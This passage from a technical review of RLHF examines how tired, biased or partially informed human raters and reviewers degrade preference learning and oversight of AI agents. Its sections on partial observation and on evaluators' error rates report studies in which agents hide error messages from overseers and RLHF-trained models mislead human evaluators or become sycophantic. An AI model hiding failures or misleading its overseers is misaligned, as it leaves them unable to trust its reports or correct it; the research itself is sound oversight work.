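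No algorithm can improve on these rates, and the learner must know S or V in advance to achieve them. If it doesn't know S, the regret bound becomes S√(KT). With 10 options, 10 stretches and 100,000 rounds, the average regret per round is about 0.03 if the learner knows S and 0.10 if it doesn't, ignoring constants. *ANACONDA* (2022) notes that unless something limits the changes, every learner's total regret grows in proportion to T in the worst case.

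A tiring rater is an unusually easy case, because random flips move every winning probability towards one half without changing which option is best. If the flip rate rises a little every round, S is as large as T and the formula based on it is useless, but V is at most 0.3 when η rises from 5% to 35%. *ANACONDA* counts only changes of the best option, and here there are none. Saha and Gupta's simpler algorithm for competing with one fixed option is therefore enough to keep regret to about √(KT).

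This limit applies to regret as measured by the rater's current preferences. As the rater tires, measured regret falls for any given choice, because the rater's labels distinguish less between good and bad options. At a flip rate of one half, measured regret would be zero whatever the learner picked. The true regret in each round is the measured regret divided by 1 − 2η_t. If the flip rate η_t is at most 35%, true regret is at most about 3.3 times measured regret, so the guarantee still limits true regret.

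### Flip rates in real preference data

All these corrections need flip rates, and existing estimates for the same data can differ widely. For Anthropic's public dialogue dataset, Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and got the best results with 10%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* flagged 125,334 of the dataset's 321,600 labels as noisy, or 39%. If the errors were random and the comparisons near-even, the dataset would hold as much information as about 206,000 clean labels at a 10% flip rate, and about 16,000 at 39%. The two rates may not measure the same thing, since a close comparison can look like an error.

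Estimating how the rate changes is harder still. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the standard method treats disagreement between raters as noise around a fixed preference. The available datasets typically contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, often with a timestamp. A timestamp gives the date of a label but doesn't directly show how long the rater had been working or when they last took a break.

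*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each annotator and uses the scores to weight each comparison in training. It works best when the data identify who gave each label. But, like the method of Liu and colleagues, it gives each annotator a single score, which hides any change over time.

Some people's accuracy changes considerably within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines image labels from 2,571 crowdworkers, who each labelled 200 images in a row, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much worse. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers picked out such people to simulate drift, so these cases don't show how common it is. The workers were also naming what was in a picture, not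 comparing answers.

Recent work on preference learning has mostly studied changes in users' preferences rather than in raters' error rates. *PEARL* (2026), for example, simulates users whose preferences shift over three rounds of training and then settle. The theory for known flip rates is largely in place, but there still seems to be no tested method for preference labels whose flip rate rises as raters tire.

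Such a method would still depend on the errors being random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead models the chance of a flipped label as depending on the content of the two answers. If so, collecting more labels may not correct the mistake.

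## What fails when errors are systematic

Errors are systematic when they favour particular items, such as fluent answers. Raters who make such errors often enough will choose the worse of two answers more than half the time. Collecting more labels then increases the learner's confidence in the wrong answer.

### Substance and polish

Suppose a rater compares a sound answer with a flawed one. The sound answer leads by 1 in substance, and the flawed one leads by 2 in polish, meaning fluency, layout and a confident tone. The rater judges substance with probability 1 − λ and polish with probability λ. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

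P(sound answer preferred) = (1 − λ)σ(1) + λσ(−2) = 0.731 − 0.612λ.

This drops below one half once λ passes 0.231/0.612, or about 0.38.

At λ = 0.5, the rater chooses the sound answer 42.5% of the time. The probability that a majority of labels favours the sound answer is 30% with 11 labels, 6% with 101, and about one in a million with 1,001. A reward model fitted to these labels learns a difference of −0.30 instead of the correct +1. The standard error of that estimate falls from 0.06 with 1,000 labels to 0.006 with 100,000, so adding labels makes the estimate converge on the wrong value.

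Correcting for random flips makes the error worse. A developer who assumes a random flip rate of 20% concludes that the flips have weakened a real preference for the flawed answer, and changes the estimate from −0.30 to −0.51.

Average accuracy can also hide the problem. Suppose the flawed answer is more polished in 10% of pairs, and in the rest the better answer leads by 1 in substance and 2 in polish. A rater who judges only substance is right 73% of the time. A rater with λ = 0.5 is right 77% of the time, because the better answer is usually more polished, but chooses wrongly in most of the pairs where the flawed answer is more polished.

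If the developer knows λ and the difference in polish, they can recover the true difference of 1 by including both in the rater model. A rough estimate of λ may still give the right sign. If λ is really 0.5, assuming 0.3 gives a difference of 0.23, but assuming 0.1 gives −0.16. The developer can't estimate λ from the labels alone, because people who wrongly rely on polish make the same choices as people who value it.

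Earlier work also found that rewards learned from people's behaviour depend heavily on the assumed model of the person. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed reward learning far more than the irrationality itself did. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a tiny error in the assumed model can cause a large error in the learned reward. Under further assumptions, however, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error, and in the paper's experiments more accurate models of people consistently gave more accurate rewards.

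### When reliance on polish grows

Now suppose λ starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.05 a month, with the same number of labels every month. The chance of choosing the sound answer is linear in λ, so the result for the pooled data depends only on the average λ so far.

| Month | λ now | New labels favouring the sound answer | All labels so far favouring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 58% | 62% |
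| 6 | 0.40 | 49% | 58% |
| 9 | 0.55 | 39% | 53% |
| 12 | 0.70 | 30% | 49% |

New labels start to favour the flawed answer after about 5.6 months. The pooled labels do so after 11.1 months, when the average λ crosses 0.38. Until then, a reward model trained on all the labels would still rank the two answers correctly, even though new labels start to favour the flawed one months earlier. If the developer kept only the latest three months of labels, the ranking would flip after about seven months. The average λ would rise in the same way if no individual rater changed but newcomers who relied more on polish gradually replaced the existing raters.

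### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

The last step of RLHF can turn a narrow majority of labels into a large change in behaviour. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal optimised model multiplies the odds of producing answer A instead of answer B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If β is 0.1 and the learned reward is 0.30 higher for the flawed answer than for the sound one, training multiplies the odds of the flawed answer by about 20. A model that wrote both equally often would then write the flawed one 95% of the time, although only 57% of labels favoured it.

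*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies the same reasoning to raters under stress. Suppose stress affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose, for example, a comforting answer. The share of all labels favoring that answer then rises by 3 points. If the labels were otherwise evenly split, this produces a reward difference of 0.12, which multiplies the trained model's odds of giving that answer by 3.3 when β is 0.1. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such an effect in preference data.

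Averaging doesn't remove this bias, even if the raters don't influence each other. If their errors are also correlated within groups, the developer gets less information than it would from the same number of independent raters. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much precision as 48 independent raters, and the average shift is still 3 points.

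In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit them exactly. For each pair of answers, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If these log-odds are positive on average, the learned reward favours agreement on average, and optimising the model for that reward makes it more sycophantic, at least when the amount of optimisation is small.

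The learned reward can favour correction even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs, because a few very clear judgments can outweigh many mild mistakes. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds of choosing it are −0.09, and the reward favours correction. A tired rater who stops making such clear judgments may therefore do more harm than a small drop in average accuracy suggests.

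### Guarantees when some labels are corrupt

A developer can limit the damage from wrong labels without knowing which ones are wrong or why, provided there are few of them. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume that an attacker inspects the whole dataset and alters up to a share ε of the comparisons in any way. A guarantee against such an attacker also covers raters' systematic errors, as long as these affect no more than that share.

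The method fits a reward function to the 1 − ε share of labels that the function explains best and ignores the rest. It then reselects the labels to ignore and refits, repeating both steps until the fit stops improving. Finally, it trains a policy on the resulting reward with a reinforcement learning method that also tolerates corrupt data.

One of their theorems makes these assumptions:

- rewards and the effects of actions are linear functions of d known features
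- uncorrupted labels follow the Bradley–Terry model
- the data vary in every direction of the feature space by at least an amount set by a constant ξ, which is at least 5ε
- the number of comparisons is at least of the order of 1/ε², multiplied by a factor that grows with d and with the confidence required.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected reward then falls short of the best achievable by at most an amount proportional to

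(H³ + √(Hd)) × (ε/ξ) × exp(2L + √ln(1/(2δε))),

where H is the number of steps in a task and L limits the size of the features. The exponential factor changes slowly with ε, so the limit is nearly proportional to the corrupted share. The number of comparisons, N, doesn't appear. Mandal and colleagues explain that most of their limits have the form g(ε) + c/√N, and they assume that N is large enough for the first term to dominate. More data shrinks the second term but leaves g(ε) unchanged.

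The requirement that ξ be at least 5ε is demanding. The squared distance between two answers' features is at most 4L², and this has to cover variation in all d directions, so ξ can't exceed 4L/d. For a task with one step, 100 features and L = 1, the theorem covers a corrupted share of at most 0.8%. Under weaker assumptions about variation in the data, Mandal and colleagues prove limits that grow with √ε or ε^¼. They tested the method only in preliminary simulations of a large grid world, not on language models.

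No method can remove this kind of loss entirely. For example, if careful raters prefer one of two answers 52% of the time, an attacker who changes 2% of the labels can make the data look like an even split. The data look the same whichever answer the raters prefer, so no learner can identify the preferred answer, however many labels it has.

The same limit applies to learners that choose their comparisons as they go. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) proves that, with C corrupt labels in T rounds, any algorithm's worst-case total regret is at least on the order of d√T + dC. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives an algorithm whose average regret per round goes to zero if corruption grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Over a long project, the effect of one bad month of labels on average regret therefore fades, but the effect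 of a permanent decline that corrupts a steady share of labels does not.

If the corruption is weaker, more data helps again. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) shows that under the kind of label flips Chowdhury and colleagues studied, the loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. A developer therefore needs to know how the errors arise as well as how many there are.

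### Overseers who see only part of what happened

An overseer may judge carefully but see too little of the work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study people who compare an agent's work from partial observations, such as a log that may omit error messages. The person forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the work that seems better on average under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the person had seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns to reward work that looks good to the person.

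In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide the error messages if the installation fails. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 6. A failure with visible errors is worth −5, and one with hidden errors is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. Leaving the system untouched is worth 0. An overseer who sees no message assigns probability q to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − q to it never having tried.

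| Agent's policy | True average value | Average value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 3 − 3q |
| Do nothing | 0 | −6q |

Hiding errors looks better to the overseer than showing them unless q, the overseer's level of suspicion, is above 0.83. An overseer with q = 0.9 therefore trains the agent to show its errors. If a long run of clean logs lowers q to 0.1, the same overseer trains the agent to hide them, even though they read every log as carefully as before.

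Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is general. Suppose that what the overseer sees is completely determined by what happened, and that RLHF learns a policy that is best by the overseer's judgment but not by the true reward. If the truly best policy doesn't also look best, then the learned one must do at least one of two things relative to it:

- make the overseer overestimate its work more, in a way that improves its apparent performance (deceptive inflation)
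- sacrifice real value so that the overseer underestimates its work less (overjustification), for example by producing long logs that the overseer would rather not read.

Knowing exactly what the overseer believes helps, but may not be enough to infer the correct reward function. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, the overseer's comparisons reveal only an average of the two outcomes' values. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with suppressed errors can then fit every choice, as long as it undervalues ordinary success enough to keep that average the same. Lang and colleagues prove that when no such ambiguity exists, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred reward.

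The paper tested this with a simulated overseer in four small cases. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the overseer's beliefs found it in three cases. The paper attributes one of those successes to luck, because ambiguity remained.

The theory treats the overseer as stateless, so the same log always produces the same belief. A developer could in principle use a separate belief for each month, but would have to measure each one. The result about small errors covers a small change in trust, but not a fall in q from 0.9 to 0.1.

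### Which declines fit which assumptions

| Kind of decline | Random flips | A small corrupt share | Partial observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses from fatigue | Fits if lapses are equally likely on all items and lead to guessing | Fits while lapses are rare | Poor fit, because attention varies from item to item |
| Approving unread through habituation | Fits if approvals and rejections have separate flip rates | Fits when faults are rare, but protects little | Fits if the overseer always sees only the prompt |
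| Automation bias | Doesn't fit, because errors follow the AI's mistakes | Fits if the AI is rarely wrong or people rarely follow its mistakes | Fits if people see only the AI's summary |
| Deskilling | Doesn't fit if particular faults become invisible | Fits if those faults are rare | Fits at any one time, but the belief changes |
| New raters | Fits if newcomers are only noisier | Fits if few labels change | Fits if all raters share one known belief |

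In approval decisions, the share of corrupt labels, ε, can understate the harm they do. A reviewer who approves everything mislabels only the few faulty requests, but those are the only examples that could have taught the system to recognise a fault. A guarantee that limits average loss in proportion to ε may then allow a system that never rejects anything.

As a rater's reliability declines, their errors can change from random to systematic. A tired rater may at first guess on a few comparisons, and later choose whichever answer looks neater. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) analyzes corrupt labels and a bias towards long answers together, but most theory still treats such problems separately. Before relying on theoretical guarantees, a developer needs evidence about the kind of errors raters are making,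 such as an audit with known answers.

### The training feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential loop between the overseer's decline and the system's outputs. An alert overseer examines an agent's plan and may refuse it, while a tired one approves it quickly, perhaps because the explanation is fluent. If developers count those approvals as success, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These outputs weaken scrutiny further, making the next round of approvals a worse guide to quality. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever they reward approval instead of correct, well-checked work.

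Wrong approvals and wrong rejections affect training differently. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), which uses an automated evaluator, explains that counting a failure as a success reinforces the wrong behaviour, while counting a success as a failure mainly slows learning. Overseers who approve by reflex count more failures as successes.

The loop can be written with two variables. After training round k, let λ_k be the share of judgments that overseers base on polish, and s_k the lead in polish of a typical flawed output over a sound one. Then

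λ_{k+1} = (1 − a)λ_k + b·s_k + u

s_{k+1} = (1 − c)s_k + w·λ_k

- a is the share of the reliance on polish that overseers lose between rounds, through rest or practice
- b is how much polished output adds to that reliance
- u is decline from causes outside the loop, such as long hours
- c is the share of the extra polish that disappears in each round, for example because a penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point
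- w is how strongly training turns reliance on polish into more polish.

For values of a and c between 0 and 1, the loop settles when bw < ac. An extra unit of reliance eventually produces w/c extra units of polish, and each of those produces b/a extra units of reliance. If the product, bw/(ac), is below 1, each trip round the loop adds less than the one before. The variables then approach

λ = uc/(ac − bw) and s = uw/(ac − bw).

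If bw > ac, each trip adds more reliance on polish than the last, until every judgment depends on it. For example, suppose a = c = 0.5, w = 2 and u = 0.1, and the sound answer still leads by 1 in substance.

| b | bw/(ac) | Final λ | Final lead in polish | Sound answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 2.2 | 38% |
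| 0.15 | 1.2 | 1 (runs away to its limit) | 4 | 2% |

With b = 0.08, the loop settles, but overseers end up preferring the flawed answer, so a stable loop can still be unsafe. With b = 0.15, starting from the levels in the first row, the majority preference flips in the fourth round and λ reaches 1 in the tenth.

The threshold also depends on the flawed answer's lead in polish. It is 0.50 at a lead of 1, 0.38 at the lead of 2 assumed earlier, and 0.32 at a lead of 4. It never drops below about 0.316, however polished the flawed answer becomes. Overseers who keep their reliance on polish below that level will always prefer the sound answer on average, as long as its lead in substance doesn't shrink.

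The type of decline matters because *a* measures recovery. Fatigue mostly passes overnight, so *a* is close to 1 if training rounds are weeks apart, and the loop runs away only if *b* × *w* exceeds *c*. Lost skill returns slowly, if at all, so *a* is small. If *a* is 0.05 and the other values are unchanged, the loop runs away once *b* exceeds 0.0125, compared with 0.125 when *a* is 0.5. In this model, deskilling is therefore more dangerous than a much larger loss of attention that sleep restores.

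Using a simple linear equation for the human half has some support. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted models of trust to 51 people supervising an autonomous robotic system. A first-order linear model, with different settings for different situations and limits on trust, reproduced a variety of patterns. But the study measured trust rather than missed faults, and nothing was trained on the supervisors' responses.

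The feedback loop is an argument, and nobody has measured it as a whole. The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has estimated a, b, c and w for a real system. Some deployments may not have a loop. If a developer never trains on users' approvals, or rewards only work that passes an independent check, w may be close to zero. Yu and colleagues found partial evidence for the human half. Approvals of agents' code rose as reviewers commented less, though better code could also explain that. The best-known evidence for the training half comes from a 2024 experiment.

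### Experiments on evaluators' error rates

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. One task was to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answer, and the other was to write programs. For the questions, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from human judgments of similar arguments and another on a reward learned from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with simple tests.

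Thirty-five hired evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 hired students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Their approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for outputs produced after training, but the share of correct outputs barely rose.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | Catch rate before and after RLHF |
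|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Wen and colleagues calculated catch rates only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the fall. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs after training (558 seconds compared with 540), which makes reduced effort an unlikely explanation too. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after training, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

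The outputs had changed. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In the question task, evaluators found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing. In such a case, a company that tracked only its reviewers' catch rate would see it fall and might blame the reviewers, even though they would have done as well as ever on the old outputs.

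Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and argue that major bugs may explain much of the effect. According to their full account on ICLR Blogposts, the reward models in the question task never saw the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. The language model saw such a short extract that 86–88% of questions were unanswerable, so it could learn little except how to sound right.

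Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general preference reward, using a newer model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models for the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, a milder version of the same flaw.

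Wen's team replied that the limited information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. Even on that reading, the experiment shows what can happen when the source of reward can't check the facts, a situation similar to the partial observation that Lang and colleagues analysed. The experiment did measure higher human error rates, but it doesn't show how large the effect is when reward models have the information they need. In line with this, Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on correct answers misled people far less often when it was wrong.

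Newer experiments have mostly tested reward models instead of people. For each of many questions, Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as expected from their theory. *HARVE* (2026) introduces 1,203 pairs of good and subtly flawed answers, including a category in which polished writing hides errors of fact or logic.

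These tests can show whether a reward model has learned to favour agreement or polish, but not whether its raters were tired, unskilled or wrong from the start. To measure the feedback loop, researchers would need to train several models in succession on approvals from the same overseers. After each round, they would test those overseers on a fixed set of planted errors to track changes in their performance, and on new outputs with known answers to track the system.

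## Deciding how much to ask of an overseer who tires

A system can also wear down its overseer by asking for review too often. If each request lowers the quality of the next review, the overseer's error rate depends on the rule for deciding which actions to defer, and a developer who defers more actions gets more reviews of lower quality. In the earlier statistical models, accuracy changed with time or with the item, regardless of what the system did.

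In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) described an early form of the problem. They modelled an automatic alarm and its human operator, such as a pilot, as one signal detection system. They found that the best threshold for the alarm and operator together differs from the one designers usually choose, which gives the alarm alone the best detection and false-alarm rates. They also found that adjusting the threshold to the operator's workload can bring large gains.

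A heavy load can do harm without causing fatigue. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model reviewers whose limited capacity delays their decisions without making them less accurate. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who, when their queue is long, check only the outputs that seem most likely to be wrong, so scrutiny falls even without fatigue. This decline should end when the queue clears, whereas a tired reviewer needs rest to recover.

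### When more review lets more danger through

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer of a coding agent's actions who tires with each request. The reviewer's catch rate after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A reviewer with capacity C catches every dangerous action in the first C requests. After that, the catch rate drops by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%, 40 requests later.

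The simulation used 125 actions, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A guard, made up of fixed rules and a language model, gave each action a risk score and deferred those above a threshold to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through if the guard allowed it or the tired reviewer approved it.

| Capacity C | Best share of actions to defer | Danger getting through at that share | Danger getting through if everything is deferred |
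|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore rises as the guard defers more actions, then falls once the reviewer is overloaded. The best share of actions to defer changes little as the reviewer's capacity rises from 10 to 50, but the danger getting through at that share falls by more than half. A developer with a rough estimate of capacity could set a reasonable threshold and still be badly wrong about how much protection it gives.

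A simpler example shows where the result comes from. Suppose C is 25 and an agent produces 100 actions in random order. If the guard defers all of them, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25, an average of 59% of those in the next 40 and 20% of those in the last 35, or about 56% overall.

If the guard defers only the riskiest 40 actions, which hold 70% of the danger, the reviewer's average catch rate is 94%, so they catch 0.94 × 70%, or about 66%, of all the danger. Deferring fewer actions is better as long as those 40 hold more than 0.556/0.94, or about 59%, of the danger. If the guard picked 40 actions at random, they would hold only 40% of the danger, and the reviewer would catch about 38% of the total.

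To see the whole curve, suppose the riskiest n actions hold a share (n/100)^0.39 of the danger, which gives 70% for the riskiest 40.

| Actions deferred | Share of danger deferred | Reviewer's average catch rate | Share of all danger caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58% | 100% | 58% |
| 40 | 70% | 94% | 66% |
| 50 | 76% | 87% | 66% |
| 75 | 89% | 67% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 56% | 56% |

The best number of actions to defer to the overseer is about 48 out of 100. Each extra request leaves the overseer less attention for the others. If 10 of the 100 actions are dangerous, the riskiest 40 contain 7 of them. Deferring one more action lowers the average catch rate from 94.0% to 93.4%, which loses about 0.044 catches, so the extra action is worth deferring only if it has at least a 5% chance of being dangerous.

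Turan states that the fatigue curve is assumed and that its shape produces the inverted U. How steeply the curve falls matters most. In the English breast-screening trial, the best estimate was a 4% fall in detection over 100 cases. With a decline that gentle, deferring 40 actions would work better than deferring all 100 only if those 40 held about 99% of the danger. The fall among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%, was much steeper, but fatigue may not have caused it. Nobody knows which decline is closer to that of a developer approving commands.

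The simulation also assumes, unrealistically, that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action, and Turan says it therefore understates how many get through. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two policies. If the reviewer caught only 17% of dangerous actions when fresh and declined in the same proportion, both policies would catch 17% as many as before, and the break-even share would still be 59%.

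The order of the actions also matters. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, deferring all 100 would catch about 78% of the danger, more than any number in the table, because the less risky actions couldn't draw attention away from the riskier ones. A team could sort a day's pull requests this way, but an agent that needs permission to run its next command can't wait for the rest of the day's commands to arrive.

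### A small test with people

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared people who received different numbers of approval requests. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny all 18 actions. Another group of 44 saw only the 10 that a model had flagged, including all seven that overreached.

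People who saw every action approved 40.3% of the overreach, and those who saw only the flagged actions approved 46.1%, so fewer requests brought no visible benefit. This is slightly surprising because research on rare targets suggests that people should reject more readily when faults are common, and overreach made up 39% of the requests in the first group and 70% in the second.

The result is consistent with Turan's curve, which predicts no difference if capacity is 25. Eighteen requests in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone. But the result suggests that cutting the number of requests won't help reviewers who approve overreach for reasons other than fatigue. For example, 88% of those who saw every action allowed an unrequested call to the airport, perhaps because it seemed useful.

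### FALCON: saving attention for later cases

Turan's guard uses one threshold throughout. A better policy might give an easy case to the AI, even when the reviewer is fresh, to save the reviewer's attention for a harder one. Suppose a person is right 100% of the time on the first case they receive and 60% on the next, while an AI is right 90% of the time on an easy case and 50% on a hard one that follows. If each case goes to whichever is more accurate at that moment, the person gets both, and the expected number of correct answers is 1.6. If the AI takes the easy case, the person is still fresh for the hard one, and the expected number rises to 1.9.

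*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a method that learns to plan ahead in this way. FALCON is a form of learning to defer, in which a system learns both to answer and to decide when a person should answer instead. Most earlier methods assume that the person's accuracy is constant.

FALCON's simulated person warms up and then tires. If they have handled ρ cases in a session of L cases, their accuracy is

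w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (ρ/(aL))² up to ρ = aL, and

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − bL))) after that.

Accuracy rises from w₀ to w_peak, then falls along an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve towards w_base. The parameter a sets when accuracy peaks, b sets when the decline is half complete, and k sets how steep the decline is. One example in the paper uses w₀ = 0.9, w_peak = 1, w_base = 0.7, a = 0.05, b = 0.375 and k = 0.1. In a session of 200 cases, an overseer with these settings starts at 90% accuracy, peaks after 10 cases and is still at 98% after 50. Accuracy then falls to 85% after 75 cases and 72% after 100.

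The method treats the session as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices in which each choice earns a reward and may change the state. The state is the current case and ρ, the person's workload so far. Deferring a case to the person adds 1 to ρ, while leaving it to the AI keeps ρ the same. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1. Because ρ is part of the state, the learned policy can account for how deferring a case now makes the person less accurate later.

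A constraint keeps the person's share of the cases between two limits. To have the person handle about 60% of cases, for instance, Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65%. During training, a penalty on deferring cases to the person grows whenever that share is above the upper limit, and a penalty on keeping cases grows whenever it is below the lower one. The policy therefore learns which cases to defer, but the developer still has to choose what share the person should handle.

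Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, using simulated people with a range of fatigue curves. They averaged each method's accuracy over all possible divisions of the work, from all human to all AI. FALCON beat the best competing method by 3.0 points on everyday objects, 0.9 on colon tissue, 1.1 on emotions in photographs and 1.5 on mouse bone.

On the set of everyday objects, they also varied how fast the person tired. For each test below, they trained each method for the fatigue curve used in that test.

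| Simulated person | FALCON | Best method assuming constant accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Tires at a normal rate | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Tires rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

The faster the person tires, the more there is to gain from planning. When the person barely tired, dividing the work between the person and the AI gave no advantage over leaving it all to the better of the two. FALCON also stayed ahead by 2.5 to 4.6 points when the researchers tested it with these three people without retraining it for them. Its memory of earlier cases doesn't fully explain this lead, since adding the same kind of memory to a simpler method helped when the AI did most of the work but made results worse when the person did.

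For a more realistic curve, Zhang and colleagues used a 1997 study in which the rate of correct recalls by people reading mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films. FALCON again did best, but the test used colon images and a simulated person who followed that curve. The decline is also much gentler than Turan's. If it were linear, a guard that deferred only the riskiest 40 of 100 cases would do better than one that deferred everything only if those 40 held more than about 95% of the danger.

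The simulation simplifies fatigue in two ways that matter in practice. It treats every case as equally tiring, although reviewing a subtle security flaw probably takes more effort than reviewing a renamed file. It also lets the person recover only between sessions, so the policy can't learn when to offer a break.

### Following a person's accuracy over time

FALCON counts cases but doesn't check how well the person is doing. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* instead uses the person's recent results. Its starting point is a rule for deferring case x at time t:

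defer if P_t(person is right | x) ≥ max_y P(y | x).

The right-hand side is the AI's chance of being right if it gives its most probable answer y. The chance of error is 1 minus the left-hand side if the AI defers and 1 minus the right-hand side if it answers, so following the rule minimizes the chance of error. If the AI has a 90% chance of being right, it should defer to a person who is right 95% of the time at the start of a session, but not once their accuracy has fallen to 85%.

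Tracking an overseer's decline helps only if it changes whether the overseer or the AI is the better choice. If the overseer's chance of deciding correctly falls from 99% to 93%, they are still better than an AI with a 90% chance, so a method that ignored the decline would make the same decision.

Applying the rule to one case at a time is enough here because the person's accuracy depends on a case's position in the sequence, not on how many cases they have handled. A person who received no cases for an hour would tire as much as one who received hundreds. If handling cases caused the fatigue, the rule could waste the person's attention on easy cases, as in the two-case example above.

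The paper's main method is a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. At each step, it receives the current item and whether the person was right on the last deferred one, even if that was many steps ago. The paper compares this network with a standard method that ignores time.

The first test used CIFAR-10H, a dataset that includes answers from the 2,571 image labellers mentioned earlier. The researchers compared each labeller's accuracy on their first 100 images with their accuracy on their last 100. It fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 labellers. Nine of those 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, so the usual screening would not have removed them.

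These declines were large but rare, affecting 0.7% of workers, or 0.35% counting only those who passed the checks. If everyone had a steady accuracy of 95%, chance alone would produce only one or two such declines. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images don't explain the declines either. However, the task was too short to show much about a full day of work.

The researchers simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three of the 18 workers: one with a steep late decline, one with a brief lapse and one with more gradual changes. The network raised the accuracy of the person and AI together by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points respectively. When the researchers replayed the workers' actual answers instead, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was not statistically significant. The replay gives weaker support than a test on new answers would, because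 the accuracy curves used for training came from the same answers.

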